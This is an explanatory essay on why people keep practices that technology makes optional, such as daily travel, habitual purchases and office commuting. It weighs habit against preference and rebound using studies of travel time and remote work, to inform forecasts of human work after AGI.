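# Why people keep practices that technology makes unnecessary, and what this means for forecasts of life after AGI

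## Why a practice can outlast the need for it

An optional practice is something people once had to do to reach a goal but can now skip, wholly or in part, because of technology. Shopping for groceries in person is an example, since people can now have them delivered. Some optional practices die out within a few decades, while others show little sign of decline. This difference matters for forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do all, or nearly all, the economically valuable work that people do. AGI would make most paid human work an optional practice. Whether people would still hire, watch and consult one another would depend partly on the machines and partly on why people keep up practices they no longer need.

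*Technology could replace us. Doesn't mean it will*, a short Freewheeling Bitesize post by the transport writer Thomas Ableman, illustrates the hopeful answer with everyday travel. Most people still go out every day, even though they can now work, shop, bank and socialize from the sofa and should hardly need transport. Ableman thinks they go out because they want to. By the same reasoning, AI may not replace people even if it could.

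Many people who go out each day have to, because jobs such as bricklaying can't be done from home. A bigger weakness in the argument is that it explains every case by what people want. Ableman's longer essay, Freewheeling's *AI & Work*, is more mixed. It recalls a school trip to Ford's factory at Dagenham, where robots had taken over nearly the whole production line, and concedes that people once demanded lift operators and now do not. When lift operators were still common, someone could have used the sofa argument to predict that they would last, and would have been wrong. To judge whether a surviving practice is more like the daily trip out or the lift operator, one has to know what sustains it.

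### Six explanations

There are at least six candidates.

1. The substitute is incomplete. Trains on London's Victoria line drive themselves, but Ableman says that passengers still want a driver on board for reassurance.
2. People value the practice for itself. An expensive greengrocer has opened in Ableman's part of London, and its customers, who could use a supermarket, pay extra for the experience.
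3. The savings rebound, meaning that people spend the time or money a technology saves on more of the same activity. Ableman expects AI that writes spreadsheet formulas to leave offices doing more analysis than before, "almost certainly, much too much." (Faster transport may have had a similar effect on how far people travel.)
4. People must coordinate, so that nobody gains by switching alone. The United States keeps its nonmetric units despite the metric system's clear advantage, as Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, point out, and one American who changed to kilometers would only confuse the neighbors. Colleagues who share an office may face the same problem.
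5. Rules or interest groups protect the practice. In February 2014 London Underground workers went on strike over a plan to close ticket offices and cut jobs, a dispute that Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, describe.
6. People are inert. A colleague of Samuelson and Zeckhauser ate a ham and cheese sandwich on rye every working day for 26 years. One day in 1968 he ordered chicken salad on whole wheat, and he was still ordering it every working day when they wrote.

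Only the sandwich is a case of inertia in the strict sense. Behavioral inertia means continuing a practice because it is the existing one, through habit, switching costs or a bias toward the status quo. A simple test is to imagine a newcomer who has no history with the practice but faces the same prices, rules and neighbors as everyone else. In the first five cases, something in the present sustains the practice, and it would affect the newcomer too. A newcomer to the United States buys gasoline by the gallon. A newcomer to London cannot close a ticket office that a union has saved, and will worry about an empty cab on the Victoria line if there is good reason to. But a newcomer to the diner would look at the whole menu, having no history of ordering the sandwich.

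The same test identifies a lasting preference, which means wanting the practice for itself, so that even someone with no history of it would choose it. This is narrower than the ordinary sense of "preference." The man with the sandwich presumably liked ham and cheese, but nobody knows whether he would have picked it on a first visit in 1967.

Inertia is the only one of the six reasons that should fade simply because time passes. Habits break when people move house, fall ill or find their usual choice unavailable, and people who never formed the habit gradually replace those who did. The protection a practice gets from an incomplete substitute also tends to weaken, but that depends on engineering progress. AGI would by definition remove much of this protection, at least where buyers care about the work and not about who does it. The other four reasons have no built-in tendency to fade. A preference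 persists if it really is a lasting one, and a rebound lasts until people have had enough of the activity. Coordination can sustain a practice for generations, which can then end suddenly when enough people expect the others to switch. Legal protection can end with a single vote, though it can also outlive everyone who asked for it.

These explanations are hard to tell apart from outside. Passengers who wanted a lift operator might have said that they valued the human presence, and so might passengers on the Victoria line now. Ableman's essay argues that people want a human on the Underground, then bets that they will ride small driverless shuttles with no staff, and admits the inconsistency. Ableman's defense is that a small, self-contained vehicle may feel safe enough. If so, passengers wanted a driver in order to feel safe, and automation was an incomplete substitute because it didn't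 give them that feeling.

### Telling habit from taste

Economists faced this problem when studying work and unemployment. People who had a job last year are more likely than others to have one this year. *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) gives two explanations. Working may change a person's skills, wants or opportunities, so that they later behave differently from an otherwise identical person who didn't work. Heckman called this true state dependence. The other explanation, which he called spurious state dependence, is that people may differ all along in ways the data do not record, and those more inclined to work are more likely to have a job in both years.

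Heckman illustrated the difference with urns. Suppose each person draws a ball from an urn every year, and a red ball means working. In one version, the urns differ from person to person, and each person puts the ball back, so the contents never change. A run of red draws then suggests that the urn probably holds a lot of red balls, but the draws don't affect later ones. In another version, everyone starts with identical urns, and each red draw adds more red balls. Both versions produce people who keep doing what they did before. For an optional practice, the first version represents taste and the second represents habit.

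With records of the same people over many years one can try to separate the two. In its simplest form Heckman's regression is

d(i,t) = φ(i) + δ · [sum of d(i,t′) over all earlier periods t′] + U(i,t)

where d(i,t) is 1 if person i works in period t and 0 otherwise, φ(i) is that person's own standing inclination, U(i,t) is chance, and δ measures how much past work raises the probability of present work. If an analyst pools everybody and leaves out φ(i), people with a strong inclination will have both a long work history and a job now, and δ will come out too large. Heckman found that this matters a good deal in practice. For married women past their childbearing years, past employment did affect current employment, but estimates that handled differences between women badly "dramatically overstate" the effect. For younger married women the effect of past work was weak. So it is a mistake to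 read every repeated choice as a habit, just as it is a mistake to read every surviving practice as a taste.

A cruder method is to find actual newcomers, as Samuelson and Zeckhauser did in their work on status quo bias, the tendency to stay with an existing option more often than one's preferences would justify. They began with questionnaires, which 486 students answered. In one problem, some students had to invest inherited cash, while others had inherited a portfolio already invested in a particular company, which they could change at negligible cost. Across a range of such problems, students chose an option more often when it was already in place. Samuelson and Zeckhauser extrapolated that if two candidates would otherwise tie, an incumbent would win by 59 to 41. The bias was weaker when a person had a strong preference and stronger when there were more options.

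They then looked at the health plans of Harvard University employees. Only about 3 percent changed plan in a typical year, but that might just mean that people were content, and they warn that such inertia "is not itself evidence of status quo bias." So they compared employees of the same age who had joined at different times. Among those aged 52 to 61, half of the staff who had enrolled before 1980 were in the old established plan in 1986, compared with about a quarter of those who had enrolled in 1985 or 1986. Among those aged 21 to 31, the shares were 27 percent and 6 percent. Some of the longer-serving staff may have had a sensible reason to stay, such as keeping their doctor. When a cheaper version of the old plan appeared, with the same free choice of doctor, 466 people moved to it in one year. Staying to keep a doctor is not a mistake, but it still counts as inertia under the definition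 used here, since a newcomer has no such doctor to lose.

Another approach is to see who returns to an old practice after being forced out of it for a while. The London strike created such a test by accident when it closed 171 of the Underground's 270 stations for at least part of two days. Larcom and colleagues used travel card data to follow 6,946 commuters who had made exactly the same morning journey on all ten working days before the strike. A week after it ended, the share making a different journey was 5.4 percentage points higher among those who had left their usual route during the strike than among the rest. Other ways of identifying who was affected gave differences of 1.2 to 2.8 points. The old routes were open again, so the commuters who switched because of the strike had apparently been repeating a journey they liked less than one they had never tried. Most people did go back,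 however. Two days of crowded trains is a poor test of a new route, but the result hardly suggests that the ordinary commute was mainly blind habit.

*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,354 desktop search users, which suggests that preference only partly explains why people use Google. When the researchers made Google users choose a search engine, 1.2 percent chose Microsoft's Bing. The researchers also paid some Google users to try Bing for two weeks, and 33 percent of those who did kept it when they were free to choose again. Many said it was better than they had expected. Another group took $10 to make Bing their default for two days and received no reminders afterward. Two months later, Bing still had 46 percent of this group's searches. Among those who had stayed with Bing, 38 percent said they preferred it and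 42 percent said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to.

These results cast doubt on surveys as a measure of lasting preferences. The people who turned Bing down were choosing freely and paying attention, yet many of them would have chosen it after using it for two weeks. People who reject an AI doctor or teacher in a survey, having never used one, might also change their minds with experience. This argument has limits, though, because two thirds of the people who were paid to try Bing went back to Google.

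### Households that moved

Two weeks or two months may be long enough to expose a habit, but not to show how long one can last. *The Evolution of Brand Preferences* (Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow, 2012) studies this with data on American households' purchases and life histories, including where their members had lived before. The leading brand of an ordinary packaged good often differs between states. This could be because shops in each state differ in what they stock, charge and advertise, or because people in each state have grown used to different brands. Households that move make it possible to separate these explanations, because they face the same shelves and prices as their new neighbors from the first week but have different past experience.

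What movers bought depended on their past experience as well as on local shops and prices. About 60 percent of the gap between the old state's buying pattern and the new state's closed as soon as a household moved. The other 40 percent closed very slowly. Half of that 40 percent remained after more than 20 years, and a difference was still detectable 50 years after the move.

Suppose, for example, that a coffee brand has 20 percent of the market in the state some households leave and 70 percent in the state they move to. The brand's share of their coffee purchases would jump to about 50 percent when they arrived. More than two decades later, it would have reached only 60 percent, compared with 70 percent among locals.

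More than half of what looked like regional taste disappeared as soon as the movers had different shops, so it is easy to credit too much to habit. The rest faded so slowly that it could be mistaken for a lasting preference. Someone who followed the movers for ten years would see a gap that had barely narrowed since the first month, and might well conclude that these people just liked their brand. In a sense they did. Their past purchases had shaped their preferences, which Bronnenberg and colleagues describe as forming "endogenously," and the liking presumably felt the same to them as any other. But it was not a lasting preference as defined above, because it came from a history that a newcomer would lack, and it was wearing off.

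It is unclear how far this applies to more important choices. Packaged goods are cheap and rival brands are often much alike, so a shopper loses little by never reconsidering. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's finding that strong preferences weaken the bias suggests that people would drop a habit with serious drawbacks sooner. But switching coffee brands is easy, with no colleagues to persuade and no legal barriers, and it still took decades. The movers' habits faded, but children who grow up in a state get used to its brands, so the differences between states can outlast any one shopper. A practice kept up by habit dies out only if young people don't adopt it. After AGI, this would depend on whether children still grow up with human teachers and doctors, which is partly up to their parents.

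A forecast therefore has to answer two questions separately: how long the change takes, and what remains when it is over. Economists who study the spread of new technologies have long kept them apart. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, described how American farmers in different areas took up hybrid seed by fitting an S-shaped curve to each area's figures. The curve has the form

P(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

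where P(t) is the share of corn land under hybrid seed at time t, a fixes when the change starts, b is its speed, and K is the ceiling, the share at which adoption levels off. An area could be quick and stop at a low ceiling, or slow and go nearly all the way. For an optional practice the corresponding quantity is what lies above the ceiling, the share that stays with the old way for good.

Early figures are much better evidence of the speed of adoption than of its ceiling. While adoption is still low, the curve is almost exactly K·e^(a + bt), where the ceiling K and the starting term e^a appear only as a product. A late start toward a high ceiling therefore produces nearly the same numbers as an early start toward a low one. If people still do nine tenths of a job ten years after a machine could do it, that is good evidence that the change is slow, but they could still end up doing half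 of the job or none of it.

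## Daily travel time after faster transport and telecommunication

Travel has been at least partly optional for longer than most other practices. Railways, trams and cars have made places quicker to reach for about two centuries, and the telephone has made some trips unnecessary since the 1870s. That is long enough for even a slow-fading habit to wear off, yet people apparently spent about the same amount of time traveling for most of that period. If they traveled only because they had to, they should now spend much less time on it than their great-grandparents did.

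The travel time budget is the hypothesis that people devote a stable amount of time to travel each day, whatever the speed. Around 1980, Yacov Zahavi, a transport researcher then at the World Bank, found that people who traveled at all spent a little over an hour a day doing so, in cities from Washington to Bogotá. He built a forecasting model on the hypothesis. Conventional models assumed that people travel only as much as their errands require, whereas Zahavi's assumed that they have a fixed amount of time for travel and look for the best places they can reach within it. In a conventional model, a faster road saves time, which planners count as its main benefit, while in Zahavi's model drivers use the faster road to go farther.

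### Marchetti's hour

Marchetti (1994), in *Anthropological Invariants in Travel Behavior*, extended the finding from modern cities to most of human history. Cesare Marchetti, who worked at a systems research institute in Austria, started from the fact that people come home to sleep. Someone who travels for T hours a day can spend half of that going out and half coming back, so at speed v the farthest point within reach is at a distance of

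r = v · T / 2

A person who walks at 5 km/h for an hour a day can get 2.5 km from home and back, which gives a territory of about 20 square kilometers. The land around Greek villages averages 22 square kilometers. Marchetti adds that no large city before 1800 had walls more than 5 km across.

As transport got faster, Berliners used the extra speed to cover more distance rather than to save time. In 1800 the city's radius was 2.5 km, or half an hour's walk. Horse trams arrived around 1860, electric trams around 1905, the subway in the 1920s and mass car ownership after 1950, and the city spread each time. Its radius is now about 20 km, which still takes half an hour at 40 km/h. Speed and radius both rose eightfold, so the area within reach rose 64-fold.

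Marchetti's map of Berlin illustrates constant travel time well but is weak evidence for it. Nobody kept travel diaries in Berlin in 1800, and a city's radius is the longest ordinary journey to the center, not the average one. In an evenly populated disk, the average resident lives two thirds of the way out. Marchetti also writes that the present radius is "pointing to" a speed of 40 km/h, so he seems to have derived the speed at least partly from the half hour it is supposed to confirm. The map does show that Berlin's radius grew roughly in proportion to the speed of its transport, but this would be equally true if Berliners had always traveled for 45 minutes a day, or for 80.

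Marchetti thought that telecommunication had made no difference either. In a long historical series for France, the number of messages people exchanged and the number of passenger-kilometers they traveled rose together. He explained that a villager can deal with everyone face to face, but a person with a larger territory has more contacts, many of whom are too far away to see often. So travel creates a need for messages instead of being replaced by them. This is plausible, and video calls between people who met at a conference would be a modern case. But France also became much richer over the period, and richer people buy more of both. The telegraph and telephone could therefore have replaced quite a lot of travel, as long as economic growth added more than they replaced.

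Long series of this kind can also overstate the growth in travel. Marchetti estimates that average speed in France rose by about 3 percent a year for 200 years, which compounds to a factor of about 370 and would turn a walking pace into more than 1,800 km/h. The estimate is this high because the underlying chart covers only distance traveled in vehicles and leaves out walking, which was how most people used to get around. Part of the apparent growth in travel therefore comes from people taking a tram or a car for trips they would once have made on foot.

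Marchetti attributes the one-hour figure to instinct. He argues that people are territorial animals who want to cover as much ground as they can, but also cave animals who want to be safely home by night, and that an hour a day in the open balances these drives. The evidence for this is very weak. Marchetti writes that the territorial part "does not need demonstration" and offers no evidence for it. The only direct evidence is that prisoners serving life sentences, who have nowhere to go, walk outdoors for an hour a day, but the prison usually decides how long they get in the yard. The theory also does not explain why the drives would balance at one hour, or why that would stay the same after people began to travel in closed vehicles, with no predators to fear.

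Marchetti similarly infers a "money instinct" from households spending about 13 percent of their income on travel, and an instinct for managing risk from American road deaths staying near 22 per 100,000 people since Henry Ford's time. Yet in Marchetti's own figures, households without cars in Washington, Minneapolis–St. Paul and Nuremberg spent only 3 to 4 percent. Marchetti attributes this to underpriced public transport. That may be right, but if prices explain the difference, a money instinct adds little to the explanation.

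### How constant is the constant?

Daily travel time could be constant at about an hour even if the explanation for it is wrong. *TTB or not TTB, that is the question* (Mokhtarian and Chen, 2004) reviews more than two dozen studies of how much time people spend traveling. Researchers who believe in a constant disagree on its value. Zahavi's estimates range from 1.1 to 1.3 hours a day per traveler, while other researchers estimate 50 minutes to 1.3 hours per person.

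Zahavi averaged travel time per traveler, counting only people who made at least one motorized trip during the survey, while the others averaged it per person, counting everybody. The average per traveler equals the average per person divided by the share of people who traveled. Suppose that people average 60 minutes a day and that 80 percent of them travel on any given day. A one-day survey will give 75 minutes per traveler. In a week-long survey, perhaps 98 percent will travel at some point, so the same behavior will give 61 minutes per traveler.

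Zahavi chose to measure travel time per traveler because that figure was stable and the per-person figure was not. Geurt Hupkes, another advocate of constant travel time, found that the per-person figure was stable. The two figures cannot both be constant if the share of people who travel changes. Mokhtarian and Chen suspect that researchers picked whichever measure fit their preconceptions, since nobody had given a reason in advance for preferring one.

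Many of the surveys also left out walking, which made up 30 to 40 percent of British travel time in the 1970s. Leaving it out makes travel time seem to grow whenever people switch from walking to driving. People forget short trips, but survey designers have become better at prompting them to remember, so later surveys tend to record more travel even if people are not traveling more. Diaries also differ in whether they count waiting for a train as travel.

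With those warnings, the table gives the trends that Mokhtarian and Chen collected.

| Place | Period | Daily travel time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States, national surveys | 1954–1990 | Unchanged |
| Minneapolis–St. Paul | 1970–1990 | About constant, while speeds and distances rose |
| Washington, D.C., area | 1968–1988 | Rose, but the 1968 survey left out walking and cycling |
| San Francisco Bay Area, weekdays | 1965–1990 | Rose from 52 to 64 minutes per person by 1981, then slipped to 62 |
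| Kyoto, Osaka and Kobe | 1970–2000 | Rose |
| Three of the four largest French metropolitan areas | 1976–1998 | Rose |
| Sweden, ages 20 to 64 | 1978–1995 | About 80 minutes until 1991, then down to 69, partly because interviews moved to the telephone |

Differences between places are larger. A study of twelve countries in the 1960s found average travel times of 39 to 90 minutes a day. The study describes this as a "remarkably narrow range", but the highest average is more than twice the lowest. Differences between people are larger still. In one study, men with full-time jobs spent about three times as long traveling as retired women. Mokhtarian and Chen conclude that travel time is not constant, except perhaps when averaged over the largest groups, and that nobody understands very well why it would be constant even then.

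So constant daily travel time is not a law of nature, but travel time still changed surprisingly little compared with speed. In the Bay Area it rose by about a quarter and then stopped rising, and in most of the other places it rose or held steady. If faster transport had simply saved people time, the table would show many large falls. The only large fall is in Sweden, and it is partly an artifact of the survey.

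### Why speed need not save time

Some researchers disliked the travel time budget because it seemed to clash with ordinary economics, which treats travel as a burden that people minimize. Mokhtarian and Chen see no necessary conflict, because people weigh how attractive a destination is against how long it takes to get there. When travel becomes faster, a better job or a cheaper house farther out becomes worth the trip, and people who make that trip are still doing the best they can for themselves.

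A simple model, which is not from their review, shows how this can hold travel time steady. Suppose that someone traveling for T hours at speed v covers a distance vT. Suppose also that each doubling of that distance is worth the same amount to them, because it opens up better places to work, live and shop, and that every hour on the road costs them c. Their net benefit is

U = a · ln(vT) − c · T

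where a measures how much they gain from getting farther. The benefit is greatest when an extra minute of travel adds as much as it costs, which means a/T = c, and so

T = a / c

The resulting travel time does not depend on speed. A person who can go eight times as fast will travel for the same time and get eight times as far, like the Berliners, even without an instinct or a fixed budget for travel time. This result holds only if the gains from distance grow logarithmically. If they tail off more slowly than that, faster transport makes people travel for longer, and if they tail off more quickly, it saves some time. Real places could easily differ from the logarithm in either direction, which may be why the trends in the table are mixed.

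Unlike the instinct theory, the model also implies what would make people travel less. They would travel less if they gained less from going places (a lower *a*), for instance because they could get the same thing at home, or if they gave up more by spending time traveling (a higher *c*), for instance because they had something better to do at home. Telecommunication could change both *a* and *c*, whereas faster vehicles change neither.

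People probably take years to respond to faster transport by travelling farther. According to a Japanese study that Mokhtarian and Chen cite, cutting ten minutes from people's commutes would lead them to spend about seven more minutes on activities at home, two more on activities elsewhere, and less than half a minute on additional travel. If people kept their daily travel time fixed, they would spend all ten minutes on additional travel. The rebound presumably comes later, when people move house or change jobs and the city spreads.

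### Do people want the journey?

In this model, travel is only useful for getting somewhere. But some people enjoy travel itself, and if enough do, part of the daily hour of travel could reflect a lasting preference.

One way to find out whether people want some daily travel is to ask workers how long their ideal commute would be. In a survey that Mokhtarian and Chen describe, about 1,300 workers in the San Francisco Bay Area gave an average of 16 minutes each way. Very few people answer zero to such questions. In 2001, Mokhtarian and Ilan Salomon suggested asking people whether they would teleport instead. They reasoned that someone who travels only to get somewhere would say yes, while someone who likes traveling would say no.

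Russell and Mokhtarian (2014), in *How real is a reported desire to travel for its own sake?*, found that people's answers about teleporting were inconsistent with their answers about travel time. In a New Zealand survey of 512 commuters, 79 percent said they would teleport to work or study if they could. Yet only 3 percent of the same people gave zero as their ideal commute time, the median ideal was 10 minutes, and only 19 percent called their travel time wasted. In another New Zealand survey, of 1,039 bus and train passengers, two thirds said they would have teleported instead of making that day's trip, but only 18 percent thought their time on board was wasted.

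Russell and Mokhtarian offer several explanations. A commuter who now travels for 45 minutes and would like to travel for 10 may choose teleporting because zero is closer to 10 than 45 is. People who would rather not travel may also make the best of the journey by reading on the train, and then truthfully report that the time was not wasted. Teleporting also sounds like fun. In 48 telephone interviews with passengers, 37 said at first that they would teleport, often laughing, but some then thought of drawbacks. One man who travelled for an hour and a half each way said the journey gave him time to "wind down" and get home with a different mindset.

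The answers also vary with how people travel. SSTI's *Bicycle commuters experience joy, but motorists would rather teleport* (2020), an article from an American transport policy group, reports a survey in which 73 percent of drivers said they would teleport, compared with 34 percent of cyclists and 27 percent of pedestrians. This difference is plausible, since walkers and cyclists get exercise and often chose to travel that way because they like it. But in the New Zealand survey of commuters, 67 percent of walkers said they would teleport. The two surveys differ by 40 percentage points on walkers, so neither figure deserves much weight.

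Among the bus and train passengers, 81 percent of those under 25 would have teleported, compared with 37 percent of those over 65. People may grow attached to journeys by making them for decades, in which case some of the apparent liking would be habit. Another possible explanation is that retired people are in less of a hurry.

These surveys suggest that most people want to travel less than they do, and that a minority want some travel for its own sake. If commuters' stated ideal of 16 minutes each way is accurate, they would happily keep about half an hour a day. The teleporting answers suggest that many of them would give up even that. But those answers may be unreliable, because none of the respondents has tried teleporting and preferences can change with experience, as they did for the Google users who turned down Bing until they had tried it.

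The question also doesn't test whether people want to go out, because someone who teleports to a café has still gone to a café. Ableman's claim that people go out because they want to is mainly about being somewhere other than home, and someone could want that and still hate the bus ride. A faster bus would give that person no reason to go out less, but a good enough substitute for the café might.

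### Less travel and more time at home

Americans have been going out less since the early 2000s. *Homebound* (Sharkey, 2024) reports that adults spent 99 more minutes a day at home in 2022 than in 2003. Its data come from the American Time Use Survey, in which people account for everything they did over 24 hours. Time at home rose fairly steadily until 2019, jumped in 2020 and fell only a little in the next two years. This would have surprised Marchetti, who also attributed time at home to instinct and listed American city dwellers as spending 68 percent of their time there. Sharkey's figures imply a similar share in 2003 and a share about seven percentage points higher in 2022.

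About 71 percent of the increase in time at home came from six kinds of activity that moved into the home: work, education, eating and drinking, leisure without a computer, exercise, and religion. In 2003 people did 13 percent of their work at home, and by 2022 the share had more than doubled. The share of religious activity time spent at home had risen by 26 percentage points by 2022, with 17 of those points coming before the pandemic. The rest of the increase came from changes in what people did. They slept and used the computer more, and they shopped, socialized and traveled less.

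Fewer than half of the people approached in recent years have answered the survey, so the trend could partly reflect who still takes part. When Sharkey removed the weights that correct for nonresponse, the increase was 92 minutes instead of 99. Sharkey also found almost the same increase among people whom interviewers had originally reached by telephone as among those they had met in person. Bias may still contribute to the trend, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it.

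*Going Nowhere Faster* (Morris, Speroni and Taylor, 2024) used the same survey, with a sample of 34,000 respondents, to compare 2019 with the years after the worst of the pandemic. Between 2019 and 2021, time spent on activities outside the home fell from 334 minutes a day to about 271, and travel fell by 13 minutes. By 2023, long after schools, shops and stadiums had reopened, time out of the home had recovered to only 281 minutes, and travel was still almost 12 minutes below its 2019 level, according to *Not Going Out is the "New Normal" Post-Covid, Say Experts*, a release from the journal's publisher. A loss of 12 minutes is 15 to 20 percent of a daily travel budget of 60 to 78 minutes.

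Working from home eliminated some commutes, but Morris, Speroni and Taylor found that this could not account for all of the drop in daily travel time between 2019 and 2023. The earlier decline also explains only part of the drop. From 2003 to 2019, daily travel time fell by about 30 seconds each year. At that rate, it would have fallen by another minute or two by 2023, and the American Planning Association's *How Cities Can Plan For Persistent Remote Work* (2025) puts the predicted drop at one minute.

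More recent American figures are consistent with people staying in. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) counts each trip as part of the activity it was for, so its published tables have no total for travel. In 2025, 35 percent of workers did at least some of their work at home on the days they worked. On an average day, 30 percent of people socialized, down from 38 percent in 2015, while time spent on games and leisure computing grew from 25 minutes a day to 37.

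Travel time has changed much less in England, where residents keep a seven-day diary for the National Travel Survey. The average person traveled for 370 hours in 2019, or 61 minutes a day. In 2024, after a pandemic and five years of video meetings, the Department for Transport figure was 362 hours, or a little over 59 minutes a day, which is about a minute and a half less. The department's *NTS 2025* (2026) gives a lower figure for 2025, 342 hours or 56 minutes a day. That figure is harder to compare with 2019 because the survey moved most households from paper to digital diaries in 2025, and people seem to leave out more short walks and car trips when they use the digital ones.

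The longer English record is probably the best evidence for a stable travel time. From the early 1970s to the early 2000s (the figures before 1989 are for Great Britain), people traveled farther each year but spent about the same number of hours traveling. Then the average journey became slower, and people covered less distance while their hours stayed about the same until 2019. This matches the small model, in which neither faster nor slower travel changes T.

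The reason the American fall is so much larger is unclear. The surveys work differently, and both have low response rates (32 percent in England in 2024). Americans may also have replaced more of their trips. England's hour of daily travel does not prove that travel time cannot fall, and the American decline may not be happening everywhere.

### Habit, rebound or preference

Of the six explanations for why practices last, rebound best explains why faster transport didn't save time. People used the speed to live farther out and to choose among more jobs and shops. This doesn't require habit, since a newcomer to Berlin who had never commuted would still compare rents and train times and might well settle half an hour from the center. People may have responded to labor-saving machines in a similar way, by doing more housework.

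People most likely kept making trips that a telephone or computer could have replaced because the substitutes were incomplete. Rebound does not explain these trips. When Marchetti wrote in the early 1990s that the growth of communication had not reduced travel, few people could do a day's work or watch a church service through a telephone line. Once they could, much work and worship moved into the home, and travel fell. The stability of travel time under faster transport was therefore a poor guide to what would happen when people could avoid the trip.

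The timing of the fall also points to inertia or coordination. Americans could already shop, exercise and hold meetings at home in 2019, but most did not change their routines until the pandemic forced them to. By 2023 they had resumed only about one of the 13 minutes of travel they had given up. Most commuters in the London strike returned to their old routes, whereas far more of this change lasted, which suggests that people made some trips in 2019 only because they had made them in 2018. Coordination would produce the same result, since people have less reason to go to the office or the bar when those they hope to see are at home. The travel surveys cannot separate inertia from coordination. Substitutes for travel also improved during the pandemic, as employers and churches bought equipment and learned to use it, so people did not face quite the same choice in 2023 as in 2019.

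Young people have had less time than older people to form travel habits. According to Sharkey, Americans aged 15 to 24 spent 124 more minutes a day at home in 2022 than in 2003, a larger increase than among older adults. The increase was also larger among people with high incomes and degrees than among poorer and less educated people, so a lack of money for going out is unlikely to be the main cause. If habit has kept older people travelling, travel should keep falling as the young replace them.

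People aren't necessarily happier this way. Sharkey found that in surveys from 2010 to 2013, people reported being less happy during activities at home than elsewhere, even when comparing different people doing the same activity. The data predate the pandemic, and people who are feeling low may choose to stay in. Still, the findings are a reason not to assume that the recent decline shows what people wanted all along. Someone might prefer an evening out with friends but stay home if the alternative is going out alone.

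People probably do have a lasting preference for travel, but a small one, perhaps for a walk or 15 minutes on a train. Their preference for being somewhere other than home looks much stronger. Americans still spent 281 minutes a day on activities outside the home in 2023, although some of that was work that cannot be done at home. Ableman is right that people still go out, but since 2003 the average American adult has moved more than an hour and a half of daily activity into the home.

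## Remote work before and after 2020

The commute was one of the first trips that forecasters expected technology to make unnecessary. In 1973 Jack Nilles, an engineer at the University of Southern California, coined the word "telecommuting" for sending work over telephone lines instead of transporting workers. He at first had in mind small branch offices near employees' homes, because few people could have a computer terminal at home. In *The Third Wave* (1980), the futurist Alvin Toffler expected much work to move into the "electronic cottage," a home with a computer and a telephone line. He thought that if even 10 to 20 percent of workers made the move within 20 to 30 years, cities, families and politics would change almost beyond recognition.

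Most workers did not switch to working from home before 2020. *The Evolution of Work from Home* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2023) traces how often Americans have worked at home since 1965, and *SWAA September 2026 Updates* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) extends the record to last summer. Both count only full days, with at least six hours of paid work.

| Date | Share of full workdays spent at home | Method |
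| --- | --- | --- |
| 1965 | 0.4% | Time diaries |
| 1975 | 0.6% | Time diaries |
| 1995 | 2.2% | Time diaries |
| 2005 | 3.4% | Time diaries |
| 2019 | 7.2% | Time diaries |
| Spring 2020 | 61.5% | Online survey |
| 2022 | 30.2% | Online survey |
| First half of 2023 | 28.1% | Online survey |
| July 2026 | About 26% | Online survey |

Remote work reached Toffler's 10 to 20 percent of the workforce about ten years after his deadline, and only because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Cities have changed since then, but not beyond recognition.

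### Counting days at home

The figures since 2020 come from a monthly online survey, the Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes. Respondents are Americans aged 20 to 64 who earned at least $10,000 in the previous year. They report whether they worked a full day on each day of the last week, and if so where. The researchers drop people who rush or answer carelessly (one question instructs respondents to say that grass is purple) and reweight the rest to match the workforce by age, sex, education and earnings. The result varies slightly from month to month. FRED's *Work from Home Rate*, a data series on the St. Louis Federal Reserve's website, gives 24.5 percent for January 2026 and 26.9 percent for March. WFH Research (2026), the survey's own site, gives about 25 percent for April and about 26 percent for June and July.

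These figures may be too high. Decker (2026), in the economics blog post *How Many People Work From Home?*, argues that people who answer online surveys are more likely to work online than others of the same age and education. The survey puts the rate of home working in restaurants and hotels at about 20 percent, which is hard to believe for jobs such as cooking and cleaning rooms. Decker prefers the time diaries of the American Time Use Survey. Buckman, Barrero and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Work from Home*, found a rate of 19.8 percent for 2023 in the diaries and almost 29 percent in the online survey. Nearly half of the gap disappeared when they excluded self-employed and contract workers from the online survey, as they had already done with the diaries. But only 36 percent of the people approached for the diaries in 2022 responded, so that survey could be biased too.

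The diaries are better for measuring the increase because the 2019 figure also comes from them. They show home working rising from 7 percent of workdays in 2019 to about 20 percent, somewhat less than threefold. The usual comparison takes the later figure from the other method and gives a fourfold increase. Even the smaller increase exceeds all the growth of the previous half century.

It is less clear that the share has stopped falling. Among people with a four-year college degree, it fell from 37.2 percent in 2022 to 34.8 percent in 2023 and 30.8 percent in the first part of 2026. Among people with no college education, it barely moved, from 20.3 to 19.1 percent. Davis (2024), in *Work from home, AI, and the labor market*, predicted a modest rise over the following five years, and executives at about 500 firms had told him and his colleagues much the same in 2023. So far the share has fallen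 instead. The households that moved between states took decades to lose their old buying habits, and home working could likewise still be settling toward a lower level.

### Why so few people did it sooner

Much of the slow early adoption of remote work needs no special explanation, because the technology was a poor substitute for the office. In the 1970s working from home often meant a briefcase full of paper, and in the 1990s it meant phone calls and floppy disks. Zoom, Slack and Dropbox did not exist in 2000. The share of American adults with broadband at home was zero that year and passed 70 percent only in 2018. So the puzzle of why people kept commuting covers perhaps the last ten years before the pandemic, not the whole period since Nilles.

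It is still puzzling that remote work was uncommon before the pandemic. People had the same tools in March 2020 as in January, and within weeks they were using them for most of the country's work. A preference for the office doesn't explain it either. In a 2017 experiment that Buckman and colleagues describe, applicants for call-center jobs would have given up 8 percent of their pay on average for the option of working from home.

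Barrero and colleagues put most weight on experience. Few employers or workers knew how well home working would go, because few had tried it. When the pandemic forced them to, most American workers found that they got more done at home than they had expected, and so did the average worker in a sample of 27 countries. Employers planned more home days afterward for the workers who had been most pleasantly surprised. Home working also remained more common in countries and regions that had imposed longer and stricter lockdowns. This last finding is the most persuasive, since better software alone would not have made the length of a lockdown matter. (Places with stricter lockdowns may have differed in other ways, of course, such as how many people had desk jobs.)

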